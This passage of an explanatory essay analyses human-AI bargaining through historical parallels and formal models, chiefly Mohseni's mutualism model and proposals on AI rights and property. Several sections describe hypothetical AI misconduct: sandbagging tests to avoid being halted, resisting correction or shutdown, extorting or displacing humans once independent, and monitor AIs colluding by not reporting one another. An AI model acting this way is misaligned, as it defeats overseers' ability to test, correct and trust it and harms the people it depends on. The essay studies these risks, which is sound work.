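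American slavery shows the first effect at its worst. The cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seeds, made cotton much more profitable after 1793. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Enslavers profited from these people's labour and had no need to share the profits, because the workers could not legally leave.

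Force is less effective for work that needs care. Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that threats can get more effort out of people but not more care. A labourer may dig faster under threat, but a frightened craftsman makes mistakes or quietly spoils the job. Owners therefore tended to reward slaves who did skilled work, and sometimes let them earn their freedom.

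### The Highland Clearances

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands once wanted their tenants to stay, but later wanted them gone. Clan chiefs had valued tenants as soldiers. After the British government crushed the last Jacobite rising in 1746 and broke the clans' military power, chiefs increasingly cared about rent.

On the west coast and islands, tenants remained useful to landlords for some decades because they gathered seaweed and burned it to make kelp, an ash used in glass and soap. The wars with France cut off cheaper foreign supplies, and kelp made landlords rich. When tenants began emigrating to America, landlords lobbied for a law, passed in 1803, that made the voyage much more expensive, officially for the passengers' safety. After the wars, foreign supplies returned and the price of kelp collapsed. Landlords now wanted fewer people, and some who had opposed emigration began paying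 for it or evicting those who refused to go.

In the inland Highlands, a sheep farmer could pay far more rent for a glen than the families who lived there, and he needed only a few shepherds. Between about 1807 and 1821, the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people from its inland valleys to small plots by the sea, and its agents burned houses to stop them from returning. Historians still argue about how many Highlanders were forced out and how many left to escape hunger and overcrowding. But it is fairly clear that landlords removed tenants who could still work and pay some rent because the land brought in more without them.

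Most of the evictions were legal, since few tenants had a lease that could prevent them. In 1886, Parliament gave crofters (small tenant farmers) security of tenure. Their labour had not become more valuable, but they had staged rent strikes and occupied land, and many had gained the vote two years earlier.

### Settlers, landlords and AI

The Clearances are the closest parallel for AI as a tool. The owner of land and a power supply may earn more from a data centre than from tenants or farms, and would not need an army to replace them. Sheep farmers could pay more rent than the Highland tenants, just as Adam's copies would have outbid Betty for her rented plot. Whether something similar happens with AI depends on what people own and what governments allow. Unlike the Highland tenants, who got the vote only later, people in most rich countries can already vote.

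North America is the closer comparison for an AI system with its own goals, though humans would start from a much stronger position than any tribe did. Humans own the power stations and chip factories, and AI still relies on human workers to keep both running. Humans also train AI systems and can try to give them goals that include human interests, whereas no tribe had any influence over how the settlers were raised.

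But the tribes were also strongest at the start, and the treaties they signed then did not last. If robots gradually learn to maintain the grid, human leverage will shrink in the same way, and an AI system could keep to fair terms while it needed people and renegotiate them afterwards. Copeland's argument suggests the risk is greater still, because the AI would know in advance that its need was temporary. Humans would know this too, and might be tempted to shut it down while they still could. An AI system might one day be able to prove that it would keep a bargain even after it grew stronger, which no growing country has managed, but today nobody can inspect a large model well enough to verify such a promise.

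Competition between AI systems could help people, as competition between French and British traders helped the Cree, but only if the systems were competing for human partners. The work of Martin and colleagues suggests that an AI system with many other AI systems to trade with would lose little by breaking with humans, just as a country with ten suppliers can quarrel with one without losing much.

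An AI system would probably have less reason to fight over land than settlers did. Settlers wanted farmland where people already lived, while an AI system could put many of its data centres in deserts, at least at first. Human land might then be safe because, like Michigan, it would not be worth the trouble of taking. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully only once an AI system has a use for nearly everything and can take it with almost no effort or risk.

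Before then, coercion may be the greater danger for the people whose work AI still needs. Fenoaltea's point is somewhat reassuring, since repairing a power supply takes care and a resentful technician could do a lot of damage. But an AI system could cheaply watch every technician all the time, which no slave-owner or landlord could do.

Strong parties don't always take what they could. Luxembourg has lived safely beside Germany since 1945 and trades with it heavily. It also traded heavily with Germany in 1914, after more than seventy years in a customs union with its German neighbours, yet German troops occupied it in the first days of the First World War. Trade was much the same in both periods, but Germany's aims have changed and Luxembourg now has allies who have promised to defend it.

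## When would a bargain with AI leave humans better off?

Luxembourg's safety depends on what Germany wants, what Germany gains from trade and what it would lose by invading. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni builds a mathematical model of humans and AI from similar factors. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both species do better with it than without it. Mohseni asks when humans and AI could have such a relationship, which requires people to be better off than they were before AI.

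### How large a share people need

The model has one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is

welfare = 1 − e^(−sx)

where e is about 2.718 and s measures how much people can do with what they have. More resources always help, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, people have all the resources (x = 1) and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI then raises s, for example through better crops and medicines. People get back to 0.63 when sx = 1, so the share that restores their old welfare is

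x_h = 1/s

If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before.

The AI's output is its capability, κ, times the share of resources it keeps, as long as people get at least x̄, the share needed to sustain the human work and institutions the AI relies on. If people get less, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of κ times its share, where θ is the AI's independence.

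An AI that doesn't care about people could take everything and produce κθ alone. If it left people a share x that was at least x̄, it would produce κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above x_h. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With s = 5 and x̄ = 0.1, people need a share of 0.2, so the AI's independence must be below 0.8. Suppose κ is 100. An AI with an independence of 0.7 would produce 70 alone but 75 if it left people a 0.25 share of the resources, and their welfare would rise to 0.71. An AI with an independence of 0.85 would produce 85 alone, so it would never leave people a share above 0.15, and their welfare would be at most 0.53.

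The AI's capability doesn't affect the condition because it multiplies the AI's output with and without people equally. An AI that became a thousand times more capable but needed people just as much could gain from the same deals as before. Comparative advantage only puts θ below 1, which means that people add something to output. For a deal to leave them better off, they need to add more than the share they have to live on.

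People may also have leverage because they can do damage. Even an AI that didn't need them would leave them more than a fifth of the resources to avoid a fight in which it would lose, say, 30 per cent of its output. But if its output grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, it would lose only 3 per cent in the same fight. Mohseni doesn't count such a truce as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people.

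### A bad deal that both sides accept

People who receive an offer have to compare it with what will happen if they refuse, which may be much worse than life before AI. Suppose that without a deal, an AI would outbid them for land and energy and halve their welfare from 0.63 to 0.32. They would then accept an offer that gave them 0.4, even though they had more before AI.

Mohseni uses a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash to predict which deal the parties reach. It selects the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, with more weight on the side with more bargaining power. A side might have more power because it is more patient, acts faster or can commit to a position. The table applies the formula to an AI that needs people for half its output, with s = 5 and x̄ = 0.1 as before.

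| AI's bargaining power (from 0 to 1) | Share that people get | Their welfare (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.52 |
| Almost 1 | 10% | 0.39 |

An AI with almost all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working. They are much worse off than before AI, even though the AI would lose half its output without them.

Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but an AI that didn't care about people accepted such a deal in only 37 per cent. He chose the ranges for the assumptions, so these figures aren't probabilities. They do show that even when a good deal exists, people may well not get it.

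### Rival suppliers

So far, we have treated humanity as a single bargaining party. Suppose instead that technicians in five cities could each keep an AI system's data centres running, and the system needs only one of the five groups. The work is worth 30 to the AI, and a group that gets no contract will have 4. A group that asks for 12 will lose to one that asks for 11, and so on until the bidding ends just above 4, which is less than the 10 each group had before AI. Although the AI needs technicians, it can replace any particular group, so it keeps almost the whole gain.

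A union of all five groups could hold out for more. Chipmaking firms may have a similar advantage because there are so few of them, but other people would benefit only if those firms chose to share the gains.

Mohseni finds that competition between AI systems for human partners can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, the point at which the winning AI gains nothing from winning. If θ is 0.9, people get at most 10 per cent of the resources, half of what they need in the example. Copies of the same model might also decide not to bid against one another.

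### Promises from a growing power

An AI that is becoming more independent has the same problem as Fearon's rising country, which can't make a binding promise to keep today's terms. Suppose people and an AI system produce 100 together, and people get 30. An upgraded system could produce 1,000. Both sides would gain if it gave people 50, but it would then need them so little that it could give them 10 and keep the rest. People who foresee this will block the upgrade and keep their 30. Both sides lose out because the AI can't bind itself to giving people the 50.

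A self-enforcing contract would solve the problem, but it would have to hold against an AI that might later outwit whoever designed the contract. Mohseni recommends creating such contracts while people can still stop the upgrade, because any made later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

A partly aligned AI can make the problem worse. In one of his examples, when the AI didn't care about people at all, they blocked upgrades in 65 per cent of situations, even though the upgrades could have benefited both sides. The figure rose to 86 per cent when the AI's alignment was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it treated people so well at first that they had more to lose by letting it grow. The figure fell to zero when alignment was at least 0.998.

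People also have to know when to halt a system. If they would halt any system they found to be highly capable, a capable system has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it means well. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the system, and testers catch 40 per cent of systems that hide their abilities. Hiding then gives it a 60 per cent chance of continuing, which is worth 6, so it gains by hiding if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 6. As long as highly capable systems are rare, people will go on approving those that look weak, and they won't be able to tell from the tests which ones to halt.

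Fear of a future shift in power can also cause conflict between human rivals. In the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller warn that a country that expects a rival's AI to conquer the world has a reason to strike first. They add that the danger exists even if no such AI is possible, as long as people believe it is.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once θ reaches 1, every unit of resources left to people reduces the AI's output and brings nothing in return. Unless people can threaten it, the AI will share only if it cares about them. In Mohseni's model it maximises

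(1 − α) × its own output + α × human welfare

where α is its alignment. Suppose people already have the share that restores their old welfare. A little more would raise their welfare at a rate of s/e and reduce the AI's output at a rate of κ. An AI with all the bargaining power will give them that little more only if α × s/e is greater than (1 − α) × κ, which means that

α > κ/(κ + s/e)

With s = 5, s/e is about 1.84.

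| Capability, κ | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum needed under any bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The last column shows the lowest level of alignment at which the AI would rather give people what they need than keep everything. That level is almost as high as the one in the middle column, so better negotiators would make little difference.

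An alignment figure of 0.84 depends on how one measures human welfare against, say, paperclips, which have no natural common unit, so it does not mean that an AI system shares 84 per cent of human values. The more meaningful result is that the required alignment approaches perfect alignment as capability grows.

### Which assumptions matter?

The paper is a preprint. Mohseni used Anthropic's Claude for some of the mathematical analysis but says he reviewed the proofs himself. The main condition takes a few lines to check. The assumptions matter more, starting with the one about the AI's demand for resources.

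Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what people could do with that unit. If κ rose from 10 to 1,000 and s also rose a hundredfold, from 5 to 500, the alignment needed would stay at 0.84 and people would need only 0.2 per cent of the resources. In Mohseni's tests, about 42 per cent of cases required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but none did when that value stayed the same.

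An AI system might have a limited goal, such as running a railway well, and would then have little use for resources beyond what the railway needs. But companies will probably also build systems to make as much money as possible, and that goal has no obvious limit. People can't keep reducing their needs to make room for such systems, since everyone needs food and somewhere to live.

Even an AI with modest goals might resist correction, so people who value being able to correct it need it to care enough to let them. Mohseni shows that a more effective off-switch requires more care, because it is a greater threat to the AI's goals.

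He also assumes that independence rises with capability. But a stronger partner can keep needing a weaker one for a very long time. Mitochondria, which release energy inside cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago, and nearly all complex cells still need them. Most of their genes have moved to their hosts, which now control them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* evolved another way to do the one job it still needed mitochondria for, and lost them. Capable robots could similarly end AI's dependence on humans.

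The model's division of resources is quite crude too. An AI gets everything it needs from people at x̄ and much less just below it, whereas real output would probably fall more gradually. The model also assumes a fixed stock of resources, so whatever people have, the AI lacks. That is roughly true of good farmland but much less so of sunlight in an unused desert.

### Would an AI that doesn't need people leave them alone?

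Barnett expects wages to fall below subsistence in the long run, but he is more hopeful about avoiding violence. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he observes that modern people rarely see hunter-gatherers as a threat to their plans. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's governments, anyone who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them. He argues that as humans lose influence, AI systems will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to do so.

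This is a good argument against expecting AI systems to attack people as rivals. It's weaker against the danger that they will want the land, since farmers and ranchers displaced many hunter-gatherers who posed no threat to them. Barnett considers a similar comparison with wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests rather than out of hostility, but he doubts AI would treat people this way.

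Mohseni accepts that people would be as well off as before, though not because of trade, if AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. He and Barnett therefore disagree largely about whether AI would have a use for people's land and energy.

A critic who replied to Barnett's post thinks a peaceful settlement could amount to extortion. AI systems able to take everything could demand most of it in return for not attacking, then demand more as people grew weaker. Eventually they might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than a fight. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that even a poor bargain would leave people better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement, but he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this. In Mohseni's model, a growing economy raises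 human welfare only if people have some way to secure a share of it, so a defence of Barnett's claim would need to show that they would have one.

### One law for humans and AI

Hanson thinks the law could secure that share. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares life among very capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees want low prices and protection from thieves, and don't expect their new neighbours to want their skills or share their outlook. People could likewise live on what they own, provided the robots respected property.

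Robots would have a reason not to rob humans if the same law protected robots from one another. An AI system that helped to rob humans would weaken the rules that protect its own property, and it might be robbed next. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson therefore recommends that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions to keep the peace, so that many alliances include both.

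According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, at first glance a powerful AI gains by taking property if its value to the AI exceeds the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. The law could change this by raising the cost of theft. If a house is worth 10 to an AI, costs 1 to seize and would let its owner produce 2, the AI gains 7 by seizing it. A shared law protects the owner if the AI would lose more than 7 by breaking it, for example because other systems would stop trusting the AI.

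But AI systems might be able to exclude people without endangering one another. Many human societies strictly protected citizens' property while allowing them to own slaves, without their courts collapsing. If AI systems could inspect one another's code, they could prove to one another that they would rob only humans. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, suggests that people value general rules partly because they have limited memories, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to want the rule of law at all.

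Hanson's approach also settles for less than alignment could provide. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what someone gains from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if that economy's dearest wish were to please them. Hanson could fairly reply that law has been practised for centuries, whereas nobody yet knows how to give a machine that wish. But if people can no longer enforce the law themselves, some AI has to do it for them, and they again depend on what that AI cares about.

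### Contracts and property for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should give AI systems something to lose. Today an AI system is its owner's property, and a company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate this.

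| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| Humans attack | Humans 4, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. A single peace treaty wouldn't work, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Small contracts are easier to enforce. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cancer treatment, then make another deal the following year.

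Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff as long as both keep the peace. This raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If trade adds only 0.5, peace is worth 3.5 and a surprise attack is again the better choice. Salib and Goldstein think trade could stay valuable for longer than many people expect. But as Mohseni points out, they set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people.

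Other kinds of legal protection seem less promising to them. A right not to be switched off benefits the AI only at people's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved. Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help either if they already expect to be shut down, though a fine could deter a system that owned property.

Barnett supports the proposal and would combine it with technical controls. His critic thinks he underestimates how much human law relies on conscience. Most people never seriously consider robbing their neighbours, and they disapprove strongly of those who do. If AI systems had no such feelings, their police officers and judges would all take bribes whenever they stood to gain, and only force would make the systems follow the rules. An AI system that trades to make paperclips, for example, might make more of them if it also cheated.

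An AI system could also end its need to trade with people without breaking any contract, by using its rights to save its earnings and buy robots and power stations. A seller who refused because of the danger would lose the sale to a competitor. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems might use contracts to gain power, but argue that the rights can be expected to do more good than harm wherever they make any difference. Their case is strongest for systems that are about as capable as people and still need a lot from them. Such systems might keep their bargains for years, which would give people more time to work on alignment.

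### A balance among many AIs

In a Foresight Institute chapter, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller say they want many AI systems to keep one another in check. Their model is the American constitution, which set institutions against one another instead of trusting any of them to be good. Each AI system would depend on dealings with the others, so each would have a reason to preserve the rules of voluntary exchange. But they say that a system nearly as large as the rest of the world combined could stop respecting those rules.

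The balance could also fail without any system becoming large. Suppose aligned systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to people while uncaring ones keep everything, and all of them grow in proportion to what they keep. The uncaring systems will spread unless they lose more than 20 per cent in some other way. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take half the resources of each one caught, those systems lose 25 per cent on average and die out. If monitors catch only 30 per cent of them, the average loss falls to 15 per cent and the uncaring systems take over.

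Now suppose the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and uncaring ones don't report one another. The monitors start by catching half, but they catch fewer as uncaring systems multiply. In this example, uncaring systems die out if they make up less than a fifth of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni, who derives the general rule, recommends monitors from outside the population. His penalties include developers retiring a bad model and customers abandoning it, so people have considerable power over which systems spread, as long as they can tell caring systems from uncaring ones.

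*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that whether people benefit from AI can depend on how well buyers can tell machines apart. In the model, firms buy machines whose software decides how much output goes into building more machines and how much into goods for people. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for machines that copy themselves too much, and those machines disappear. If buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people get nothing.

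This is because a machine that diverts very little is very hard to spot. As the amount diverted gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying, so slightly selfish machines always gain ground, and slightly more selfish ones can then replace them. Ely and Szentes leave out regulators who might ban a design and engineers who might correct it. Their result is also about where the process ends, which could take a very long time to reach. But it is a serious objection to relying on competition alone, especially as the machines in their model don't have to be hostile or unusually clever.

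### Owning the machines

People who own AI systems or the computers they run on can share in the output without working. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60 of it. AI then raises output to 1,000, but total wages fall to 20. If a public fund owned enough to collect a tenth of the remaining 980, it could pay workers 98. They would then have 118, nearly twice what they had before.

In his Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander similarly hoped that governments and charities might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. He thought this would be very good at first but doubted that it would last. Companies already look for ways around rules that reduce their profits, and companies run by superintelligent software would be much better at it. An AI told to maximise shareholder value might do so whether or not the shareholders were alive to enjoy it. People also own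 the firms in Ely and Szentes's model, but the machines still crowd out everything else.

Ownership is more reliable while AI remains a tool, because courts and police can still enforce it. But payments from a public fund depend on politicians. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it, to $1,022, because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court later ruled that he could. Shares in people's own names would be harder for politicians to take away, though some owners would sell them and have nothing left to live on.

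### When the other party is human

If AI stays a tool, Mohseni's model still applies, but the second party is whoever controls the AI. Alignment then means how much those people care about everyone else, and independence means how well they could manage without everyone else's work.

Mohseni draws here on Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they rely on human labour and thought. A government that lives on income tax, for example, loses money when its citizens are too ill to work. If machines produced the revenue, the government would lose that reason to keep people healthy. This could happen without anyone being attacked, and even if the machines had no goals of their own.

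He finds the same mechanism in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The title recalls the "resource curse", the idea that countries with a lot of oil or minerals often have worse governments. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. One explanation is that rulers who need little tax revenue can ignore taxpayers.

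The evidence for this curse is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But even oil states have needed people as soldiers, teachers and officials. AI that could do those jobs too would make a government less dependent on its citizens than oil ever has.

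Mohseni works through an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls everything that an AI system still needs. Even if the system does not care about them at all (zero alignment), this elite stays better off than before AI until the system's independence reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when the system is only half independent. That gap comes from his assumption that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose if talks fail. When he gives the majority the elite's figures for both, it needs no alignment at half independence. In a democracy, people can use votes, unions and courts to narrow these differences in bargaining position, and they will find this easier while employers and governments still need their work.
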